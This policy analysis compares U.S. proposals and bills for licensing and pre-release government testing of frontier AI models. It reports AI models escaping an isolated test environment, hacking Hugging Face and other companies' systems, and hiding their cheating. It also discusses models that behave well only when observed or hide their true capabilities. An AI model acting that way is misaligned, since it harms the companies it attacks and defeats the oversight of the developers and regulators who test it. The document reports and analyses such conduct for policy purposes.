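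The developer would support its case partly with tests of the model's behavior. In one kind of experiment, a novice helps train a model on a task and an expert then checks the work. The training method has failed if the model has learned to give answers that merely look right to the novice. Because a model might behave well only when observed, the developer would also have to show that it understands the model's internal workings. For example, the developer might have to examine the internals of several models that behave identically in the test and identify which ones were trained to ignore instructions when unobserved. Wasil and colleagues admitted that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that would add much to a safety case.

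They would also examine the company, which would need good protection against theft and an emergency plan, perhaps including a way for the government to halt a dangerous experiment. Inspectors could assess its attitude to safety by observing operations, reading documents and interviewing staff, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. Regulators could use this evidence sooner than the probabilities, but a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

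*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that the regulator write specific requirements for each model instead of setting numerical limits. Before training, the developer would describe the model, estimate how its capabilities will develop and show that its security measures are in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model met every requirement, the developer would receive a "deployment card" stating how it could release the model and what precautions it had to maintain. The paper lists five major challenges. The regulator's list of requirements might be incomplete, and the experiments might not test them reliably. A developer might use a model without permission, for example inside the company.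 A compute threshold might also cover safe models, and compliance might slow American innovation.

| Plan | What needs permission | When | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Exceptionally capable systems | Before development, once such systems are near | A safety case |
| Smith | Data center, training run and release, separately or together | Before each stage | Security, regular testing, monitoring after release |
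| Future of Life Institute | The model | Before distribution | Independent audit, safety, security and net public benefit |
| Wasil and colleagues | High-risk systems | Before development or release | Risks below the regulator's limits |
| *Certified Safe* | The training run, then the model | Before training and again before release | Security and a capability forecast, then experiments for each requirement |
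| ControlAI | Training run, data center and application | Before each activity | Risk and shutdown plans, checks on hardware and customers, declared uses |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | The training run | Before training, in a later phase | A case that the run is acceptably safe |
| *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* | Very large training runs on specially built chips | Before the run, with renewals | A passed audit |

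### Comparison with drugs and aircraft

Supporters of AI licensing often cite drug approval as a precedent, but they want Congress to act before a disaster rather than after one, as it did with drugs. In 1937 the company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid version of a common strep drug after testing only its flavor, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. As *Certified Safe* recounts, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse. The modern system of clinical trials for safety and effectiveness dates from 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mainly abroad.

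The comparison is weaker for the tests themselves. A drug company tests its product for a stated use. Guha and colleagues note that general-purpose models have no single task, so a regulator can't design a test that resembles normal use, as car crash tests do. The Future of Life Institute's "net public benefit" would be especially hard to prove for a product with uses as different as homework and hacking. ControlAI's application license would let the regulator look at one use at a time, but the regulator would have far more license applications to review.

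Developers also keep changing their models after release, while a drug's formula stays the same. Guha and colleagues ask when an update is large enough to need a new license. The FDA already faces this question with AI medical devices, of which it had approved 950 by August 2024. It has begun to approve some planned updates in advance, but not, for instance, changes to the patients a device serves. That approach suits a device with one narrow job better than a chatbot. A drug also doesn't work differently because it is being tested, but Bengio and colleagues warn that advanced AI models might.

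*Certified Safe* bases its process mainly on aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each type of aircraft. It reports that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. The figure leaves out accidents in other countries, including two crashes of the FAA-certified Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

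### Whether the government could do the job

Guha and colleagues, most of them lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, make the main scholarly objection to licensing: they doubt that regulators have the technical knowledge or the institutions to do it well. An agency would need experts to write the criteria, judge applications, watch for violations and revoke licenses, and the government struggles to hire and keep such people. A single agency would also lack existing regulators' knowledge of medicine or finance.

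Licensing might also be slow. The FDA's median review time for new drugs was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. For standard applications it had fallen to 10.1 months by 2018, but researchers found that the agency may have saved time by accepting less evidence. Even ten months would be a long time in AI, because a developer may have a newer model by then. Smith supports licensing but considers speed the most important quality in an AI regulator.

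Bengio and colleagues also doubt that governments can build the necessary expertise quickly, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that if officials can't test models reliably, developers should have to show that their models are safe. This would reduce the agency's work, but it would still need staff who can recognize a bad safety case. Other plans suggest ways to fund or staff the agency. ControlAI would charge developers fees, as the FDA does with drug companies, and Smith would use contractors alongside permanent staff. He also suggests putting the licensing office in the Commerce Department, which already tests models, or in the Energy Department, which has national laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets.

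The two sides also disagree about how many models an agency would have to review. *Certified Safe* predicts few, since the most capable models cost more than $100 million to train in 2024 and might cost $1 billion by 2027. Guha and colleagues expect the number to grow because small models keep catching up with large ones. The number depends on what the license is meant to cover. The government can keep the number small by licensing only the newest and largest models and raising the threshold over time, but it will grow if the license covers every model with a dangerous capability, because that capability will become cheaper to develop.

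Evasion is a harder problem. Guha and colleagues expect companies to develop models abroad or alter their products to avoid the rules, as some have done with export controls. A paper from the Hoover Institution argues that no country can limit AI capabilities alone, because dozens of countries pursue frontier research and anyone can buy computing power. Licenses built into chips would help only if developers' chips had the necessary mechanism. The second phase of *A Narrow Path* relies on international institutions, which Congress cannot create alone.

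Guha and colleagues also worry that the cost of getting a license would protect large companies from competition. In the drug industry, the median cost of bringing a new product to market was $1.1 billion, according to one study. The Future of Life Institute replies that small developers can't afford to train the most powerful systems anyway. This is true of the smallest companies, but a license requirement could still discourage a mid-sized company from trying to reach the frontier. Guha and colleagues suggest running supervised trials of new products, known as regulatory sandboxes, before setting up a licensing system, so that officials and companies can learn what works.

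A licensing system would almost certainly need a new law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. It would also have to survive legal challenges. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines possible ones under the First and Fourteenth Amendments and administrative law, and concludes that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers design it carefully.

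In 2026 the federal government began influencing model releases without a licensing law. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, describes the result as a de facto approval system whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, from the Center for American Progress, says the administration reportedly finished a framework for frontier developers in August but did not publish it. These events weaken the argument that the government is too slow to act on a new model, but strengthen the argument that it doesn't know what to ask for. *Certified Safe* had already urged policymakers in 2024 to start writing the conditions for release.

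## Bills in Congress that forbid release without approval

Members of Congress have introduced two bills that would let federal officials keep a frontier model off the market. Under Senator Romney's S. 5616, introduced in December 2024, the Commerce Department would review new models for weapons and hacking risks. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would stop work on the most advanced models until a new federal department was ready to approve them. Representative Ro Khanna has announced a third bill, aimed at AI systems that improve themselves.

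### The review office in S. 5616

In the bill's opening findings, Romney and his four cosponsors cited warnings from the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies and others that advanced AI could help people develop biological, chemical, cyber, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also cited September 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee that the government might lack the legal authority to respond. They wanted to address these extreme risks while keeping American AI companies ahead of foreign adversaries and leaving room for new companies.

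The U.S. Senate text gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The president would appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety to run it, subject to Senate confirmation. The only required qualification is experience and expertise in national security. The staff would have to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. To attract them, the Under Secretary could hire, pay and dismiss up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the National Nuclear Security Administration, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The bill authorizes $50 million for the office but doesn't specify how long the money has to last.

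### From reports to a review

Section 5 of the bill lists the office's duties. The first would be to write procedures for developers to report how they test their models and guard the weights. The office would also have to protect any trade secrets in those reports.

Next, the office would issue standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful outputs. Developers would have to follow these standards, although the bill calls them "guidance" in one place. The standards could cover only development and training, including how developers choose and process training data. For example, the office could presumably require a developer to filter papers on dangerous viruses out of that data.

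The office would also design an evaluation that developers must run before releasing a covered model. It would measure how much the model improves a person's ability to make a weapon of mass destruction or mount a cyberattack, compared with a baseline of what that person could do without any covered model. A chatbot that only repeats what is in a library would add little. But the baseline may include help from smaller models that are not covered, so it would rise as those models improve. A new frontier model could then look safer only because weaker ones had become more dangerous.

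The bill would have the office write rubrics for judging whether a model has "sufficient safeguards" and send them to Congress, but it doesn't set a passing score itself. The evaluation, the rubrics and the detailed regulations are due within a year of enactment. If the Secretary took the full 180 days to open the office, its staff would have about six months to complete all three.

The developer would run the evaluation itself and send the results with written notice that it plans to release the model. If the Under Secretary decides to open a review, the 90 days run from the day the office accepts the notice, which may be later than the day the developer sends it. Officials would check the results against the rubrics and could demand any further materials they considered necessary. The bill doesn't expressly let them test the model themselves, so they might depend heavily on the developer's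 work.

To prohibit a release, the Under Secretary would have to find that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, and notify the developer within five days of finishing the review. The developer would get an explanation and could submit new material for a second review. The office would have to conduct that review, which could again take 90 days. The developer could also appeal the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, and the appeal might take another 90 days.

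### If the office does nothing

S. 5616 comes close to requiring approval before release, but no clause makes a developer wait for the review. Section 9 forbids releasing a model only if the Under Secretary has already prohibited it. A developer that had run the evaluation and notified the office could release its model the same day, and the model could stay on the market if the 90 days passed without a decision.

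The Commerce Secretary might be able to close this gap, because the bill allows regulations that set timelines for developers' duties. Those regulations could probably require notice three months before release. Without such a rule, a prohibition could come after the release, which would be too late if the model's weights were already public.

Another difficulty is that the definition of a covered model, read literally, would exempt the models that the review is for. A covered model must exceed the compute threshold and be "accessible to users in the United States", and an unreleased model usually isn't. A court would probably look for a more sensible reading, but a developer's lawyers could argue for the literal one.

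Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to 10 years in prison. Other violations, such as skipping the evaluation, would carry fines of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the law. A developer that never ran the evaluation would risk fines but not prison, because the Under Secretary could prohibit a model only after a review. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft had a similar flaw.

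### Why S. 5616 covers only weapons and hacking

The bill lets the office require tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The sponsors didn't explain the limit directly, but it matches the warnings in their findings and serves their aim of not burdening new companies. It also keeps the office to subjects on which the government already has experts, some of whom the eight agencies could lend.

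The main objection to S. 5616, raised by Green-Lowe, is that it overlooks AI systems that act against human interests on their own. The bill addresses such dangers only by requiring the Under Secretary to study unforeseen risks and report to Congress within three years of enactment and at least every two years after that.

Events in 2026 strengthened the objection. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI disclosed in late July that models under testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluation in S. 5616 would measure a model's hacking ability, so it might have kept those models from customers, but it would not have prevented the attack because the review begins only when a developer wants to release a model.

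### Chips and cloud providers

S. 5616 also covers companies that supply computing power. It identifies chips and computers by their export control classifications, so sellers would already know which of their products it covers. These sellers and cloud computing companies would have to check the identity of foreign customers. They would have to record each customer's name, internet address and true owner, and where the customer will use the product. They would also have to report customers or transactions that could threaten national security.

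The bill counts anyone inside the United States as a U.S. person, so a foreign national who rents cloud servers while in Boston would not face these checks. Owners of the largest data centers would only have to report where the facilities are and who owns them. None of these companies would need a license, whereas the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft required a permit for the hardware.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

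Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. In March, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safety legislation.

Sanders and Casar argued that AI companies are losing control of their products and won't stop by themselves. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently admitted that their models had hacked into other companies' systems. All three had earlier promised to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous, and Sanders and Casar accused them of doing nothing meaningful to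 keep those promises. Casar said the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck." Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders feared a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic.

The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes supporting statements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, who stressed that he wasn't speaking for his employer, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the industry's current path.

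### What counts as superintelligence

The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, but its sponsors changed their definition of the term between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from September 3, included systems that match but do not exceed human abilities. The later wording appears in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of their September 23 press release.

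| Part of the definition | September 3 | September 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability compared with people | Matches or exceeds theirs | Exceeds theirs |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to reach this level | Included | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Can destroy or disempower humanity |

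A system counts as superintelligence if it meets either the comparison with people or the alternative test. The change from "match or exceed" to "exceed" matters because, according to Roll Call, people in the field generally use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses human reasoning and "artificial general intelligence" for AI that equals it. The September 3 wording would have permanently banned both.

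The newer definition is still vague for a law that can send people to prison. The sponsors did not specify in either document whether they meant average or expert human performance. A model could beat most people at translation, chess and law exams but lose to the best specialists in each. The alternative test describes the danger more clearly, but it is harder to prove that a system meets it, since nobody can safely test whether a system can destroy humanity.

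Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's list of these characteristics includes the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. This ban might affect companies sooner than the ban on superintelligence because some of these abilities may already exist. For instance, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating.

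It is less clear that the bill bans every system with such traits. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. According to the press release, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or launching unauthorized cyberattacks. That suggests that a developer could sometimes fix a model instead of abandoning it. The department would, however, supervise the destruction of superintelligence itself.

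### The pause and the penalties

The pause would start immediately and apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 5616. Stan would end it once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, but she mentions no deadline. Both conditions depend on an administration that wants the department to succeed. A president who disliked it could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. AI companies would then have good reason to lobby for appointments, but they couldn't resume work just because the government was slow.

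After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a license, called a charter, from the department. It would also have to submit plans before developing each system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of scientists and other experts would advise the department, which would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use.

Individuals who violate or try to violate the pause or the bans could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action to dissolve the company, cancel its charter and end its business permanently. S. 5616 has no comparable penalty for companies, and its longest prison term is 10 years.

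### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

The main objection to the pause is that other countries would not have to observe it. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a broader version of this argument ten days before the sponsors introduced the bill, when lawmakers were calling for an emergency session on AI. "We will lose the race to China," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026).

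Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That supports mandatory rules, but it doesn't answer the point about China. To deal with China, the bill would have the new department work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, and the United States would use export controls to keep others from building it. But the pause would begin on the first day, with or without an agreement.

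How much this matters depends on what a country would gain by building superintelligence first. If superintelligence would obey its builder, pausing alone could be disastrous for a country. If nobody could control it, China would have its own reasons to stop, and winning the race would be worth little. Sanders and Casar believe nobody could control it. President Trump talks about it as a prize, and said "Whoever wins superintelligence wins" in the week they introduced the bill.

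Some groups that share the sponsors' fears still find the bill too drastic. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar responded to the charge of overreach by saying that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The pause would not cover smaller medical systems, but it would cover a medical model above the compute threshold. Sanders said he would rather be accused of alarmism than be a parent or grandparent "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

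### Khanna's planned bill

Khanna, a California Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, supports the Sanders-Casar bill but has also announced his own, the Human Control Over AI Act (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). He had not introduced it when he described it to CNBC in late September, so the eventual text may differ from his description.

Khanna's bill would ban AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input, at least until the government creates safeguards. A new federal agency would write and enforce the rules, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency. Developers could face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or shutdown switches, or for knowingly deploying "an unauthorized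 system". That phrase implies that some systems would need authorization before release, but Khanna's published description does not specify which systems or what evidence would be required.

Khanna singles out self-improvement because he thinks people could lose control of a system that no longer depends on them for its training. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he says that nobody has this capability yet and that governments should act before anyone has it. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned two weeks earlier that AI was already rapidly improving itself, the Los Angeles Times reported.

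The two men may mean different things by self-improvement. If the ban covers only AI that trains its successor with no human involvement, it might prohibit nothing that companies do now. If it also covers AI that helps engineers build the next model, it would interrupt ordinary work at every frontier lab, as the similar ban in *A Narrow Path* would. IANS reported that Khanna described the technology as AI that "isn't being trained anymore by human beings", which suggests the narrower meaning. Under that meaning, a company might avoid the ban by having an employee approve each step.

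Speaker Johnson objects to Congress regulating the technology at all, because its members are "obviously less qualified" than the people building it. Khanna replies that tech executives exploit this ignorance and "use jargon to confuse." The embedded auditors are a better answer to Johnson's objection, since they could give officials information that outsiders lack. They wouldn't help Congress write the law, but Khanna says many engineers and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic support him, and those supporters could help.

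Khanna argues that self-improving AI is a bigger risk to Beijing because China is a more closed society. He wants a treaty with inspections of the leading labs. At an unofficial hearing in early December, he called for global pauses on both self-improving AI and artificial general intelligence, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*. He also said that losing the AI race to China would be "an economic and national security nightmare" and admitted that a comprehensive treaty would not come soon under Trump. If Congress passed his ban before China agreed to one, the United States would risk losing that race.

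## Bills that require government testing but set no pass mark

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025, would require developers to let the government test a frontier model but would let them release it whatever the results. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed two bills in 2026. The first would give the National Security Agency (NSA) at least 21 days with a model before release. The second, written with two other Democrats, would give a new AI Safety Board 45 days and let it set binding standards.

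### What S. 2938 requires of developers

Section 4 of the U.S. Senate text requires anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10^26 operations to participate in an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at the Department of Energy. The developer must also hand over, on request, whatever the Secretary of Energy needs for the program, which can include the model's code, training data and weights.

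Section 4(b) forbids anyone to deploy such a system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)". Subsection (a) requires only that the company join the program and answer every request, so the ban doesn't depend on how the model performs in testing. A company that met both duties could still release a model even if testers found that it could help a novice make a nerve agent.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill contains no safety criteria that a model must meet, though Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a developer couldn't deploy a model until it "meets the bill's required safety criteria". Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* more accurately reported that developers couldn't deploy until they complied with the evaluation program's requirements.

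The bill never defines "participate", which leaves some room for Nextgov's reading, but a court would probably reject an attempt by the Secretary to make passing the tests part of participating. The bill expressly authorizes the Secretary to write a rule on only one subject, the definition of a covered system, and even that rule would need a resolution of approval enacted into law. The bill also requires the Secretary to recommend licensing requirements to Congress, which would make little sense if the department could already impose them.

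The department could also hold up a release by requesting more material, because a developer that hasn't supplied something the Secretary asked for is out of compliance and can't deploy. The material must be necessary for the program, but the bill doesn't limit how often the Secretary may ask, so a slow or hostile department could delay a model with repeated requests. The bill also doesn't set a testing period or make developers wait for results, so a company could join the program, hand over its files and release the model before anyone had tested it.

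### The testing program

The Energy Department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program, which would mainly collect data on how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", partly through classified tests. Testers would have to be at least as good as real attackers at jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Where feasible, the program would also arrange assessments by outside experts and blind evaluations, in which testers presumably wouldn't know whose model they had.

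Each developer would get a formal report on the risks the testers evaluated. The department would also recommend ways to contain dangerous systems and prepare for emergencies, but the bill doesn't require developers to follow this advice.

The program would also help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent. The bill defines a superintelligent system as one that meets all three tests, or could easily be modified to meet them: it can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad goals, it can match or exceed people at most tasks, and it can potentially change its own functions in ways that could escape human control. This is narrower than the Sanders-Casar definition, which requires a system to meet only one of two tests. The consequences are also milder, because S. 2938 itself wouldn't ban anything. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would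 have to give Congress options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization".

*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), the announcement from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, quotes him as saying that testing would leave "Congress and the American people" better informed. The bill's text supports this for Congress, but it doesn't require the Energy Department to publish any results. The department's report would go to the developer, and customers might never learn that a model had done badly.

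A later Hawley bill could give developers another reason to take a bad test report seriously. In October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Developers could face criminal and civil liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards against it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. If Congress passed both bills, a federal test report describing a model's hacking skills would be strong evidence that its developer knew about them.

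### Loss of control and scheming

The definitions in S. 2938 are very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs when a system does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- breaks rules that its designers or operators set
- changes its operating rules or safety limits without authorization
- operates beyond the scope that people intended
- pursues goals that they didn't intend
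- undermines oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity

Only the last item mentions harm. Read literally, the first item would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator set a limit of 200.

"Scheming behavior" means deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding the system's "true capabilities and objectives". This is closer to what worries safety researchers but is hard to detect. If a model does badly on a test of hacking, testers can't tell from the score alone whether it is hiding its skill or is just bad at hacking.

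Adverse incidents also include a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". A test before release could measure how well a model does an accountant's work, but not its effect on accountants' jobs, which would depend on how many firms bought the model and how they used it.

Definitions this broad would let officials refuse almost any model if models needed government approval. They are less harmful in S. 2938 because they mainly determine what the program collects data on. But the department's totals would be a poor basis for permanent rules if it counted an overlong essay and an escape from a secure computer as the same kind of incident. Grading incidents by severity would solve much of this problem, and the bill leaves the department free to do that.

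### Testing first, rules later

Hawley and Blumenthal want Congress to gather evidence before it decides how to regulate. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results. The bill requires the plan to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and suggest any new office, agency or funding that permanent oversight would need. The Secretary would have to update the plan at least once a year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

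There is a good argument for testing models before setting a pass mark. Officials would examine real models before they had to decide what a safe one looks like, whereas the licensing plans decide that in advance. Officials would also have time to hire experts and find out which tests work. The department could drop a useless test without having wrongly blocked or approved a model because of it.

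If the department took its full 90 days to set up the program, it would have at most 270 days to test models before the first plan was due. That might be enough time to examine the leading models once, but probably not to learn whether the tests predict what happens after release. If Congress were willing to wait, later updates to the plan could use better evidence.

The bill also partly settles in advance whether licensing is needed, which the testing is supposed to determine. Read literally, it requires the Secretary to recommend licensing requirements even if the test results suggest that none are needed. A Secretary who opposed licensing could presumably recommend trivial requirements.

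Congress wouldn't have to act on the plan. If it didn't, developers would keep submitting models for up to seven years without any rule about what the results should lead to. The seven-year limit ends the program but doesn't repeal the duty to participate. A court would probably treat that duty as lapsed, since nobody can participate in a program that no longer exists.

The bill would only partly address Green-Lowe's complaint that outside evaluators need more bargaining power. Federal testers could demand the model's actual weights, so a developer couldn't give them a preview version instead, but they couldn't make the developer fix the problems they found. A developer that cared mainly about its release date would have little reason to volunteer anything the Secretary hadn't requested.

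### Government copies and internal use

Giving the Energy Department a copy of a model's weights creates another target for thieves. The department's experience with nuclear secrets makes it a better custodian than most agencies, but S. 2938 doesn't specify how the department must store the weights, how long it may keep them or what else it may use them for. Unlike Romney's S. 5616, the bill has no clause protecting trade secrets. Developers might also hesitate to give their most valuable property to a program that must also draw up options for nationalization.

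The bill doesn't require the department to take copies of a model's weights, however. It says the requested materials "may include" weights, so the Secretary could agree to test a model on the developer's own machines. That would reduce the risk of theft, but testers would depend on the company to show them the same model it planned to sell.

S. 2938 covers internal use only in part. Its definition of deployment, like the one in S. 5616, leaves out use inside the company. The duty to participate can begin before deployment, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes "steps to initiate a training run". The department could therefore request information about a model still in training. But the system must be intended for interstate or foreign commerce, and a company might argue that a model it keeps for its own research isn't. Even if that argument failed, the department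 would have no power to stop employees from using a model that had tested badly. This gap matters because the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 hadn't reached customers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, welcomed S. 2938 when it appeared. Its president, Brad Carson, called the bill "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails" in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. A year later, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders asking for, at a minimum, binding safety standards written by the government and more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". S. 2938 has no binding standards, and its ban doesn't cover internal deployment.

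The Senate sent S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

### Three weeks for the NSA

Warner introduced his first bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), on July 21, 2026. At least 21 days before putting a frontier model on the market, companies would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center the model's weights and the software needed to run them. The bill defines frontier models by their capabilities rather than by training compute, and a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would decide which capabilities count.

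The NSA would share guidance based on its tests, but companies could ignore it. The law firm King & Spalding calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime" in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The firm also notes that a company could release its model after 21 days even if the NSA hadn't finished testing, and that the bill provides no way to settle disputes over the results.

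S. 5061 gives the testing a use that doesn't depend on a pass mark. Companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and the firms that supply their software could try a new model against their own systems in a secure NSA facility before its public release. If the model found a weakness in a utility's software, the utility could start repairing it before criminals had the same tool. Three weeks is little time to fix old industrial equipment, but it is better than learning about the problem on release day. This seems a stronger reason for early access than the voluntary guidance, because the people who would suffer from an attack could act on what they learned.

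One drawback is that more people would work with an unreleased model. Choosing the NSA may also worry developers, especially those with foreign customers, because the agency gathers intelligence abroad and could find a model's hacking skills useful. The bill restricts what outside researchers may publish about the models they test, but its sections on early access don't restrict what the NSA may do with the weights.

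A company that skipped the 21-day period would face a daily fine. Before going to court, the Attorney General would have to allow the company seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. Those seven days would be of little use to a company that had already published the model's weights.

### The AI Safety Board bill

Ten weeks after introducing S. 5061, Warner asked the Senate to pass a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. His cosponsors were Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release,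 according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

The September bill would also require frontier developers to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. S. 5061 would make reporting AI safety incidents voluntary for companies and researchers. Kim argued for the September bill by citing incidents that AI companies had disclosed in the preceding weeks.

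| | S. 2938 | S. 5061 | AI Safety Board bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Hawley and Blumenthal | Warner | Warner, Schatz and Kim |
| Federal reviewer | Energy Department | NSA | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Access before release | No fixed period | At least 21 days | At least 45 days |
| Result of the review | Report to the developer, advice to Congress | Voluntary guidance | Board sets enforceable standards |
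| Incident reports from developers | Not required | Voluntary | Required within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat |

Schatz defended mandatory standards by asking whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves rather than maximize their share value. That is a reason not to let companies set their own standards, but it doesn't settle whether the board should also approve each release.

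Roll Call's account of the bill includes no approval step. On that description, a developer could give the board access, wait 45 days and release its model without a decision from the board. The board's power over a dangerous model would then depend on the standards it wrote and how it could enforce them. If it required every frontier model to refuse requests for help with malware, a model that gave such help would break the standard, and releasing it could be unlawful even though the board had never voted on it. If the board instead set standards only for how companies test models and protect their weights, a developer could meet all of them and still release a model with alarming test results.

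The first kind of standard would amount to a pass mark. It would bring the bill close to an approval rule, except that the board would have to show a violation instead of the developer having to show that its model was safe. The 45 days would matter most in that case, because the board could find the violation before the company released the model. To prevent the release, the board would also need a power to act in advance, such as asking a court for an order.

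Warner told the Senate on September 29 that he had pared the bill down as far as possible. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects, and Cruz objected, partly because he thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. Two days later, Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

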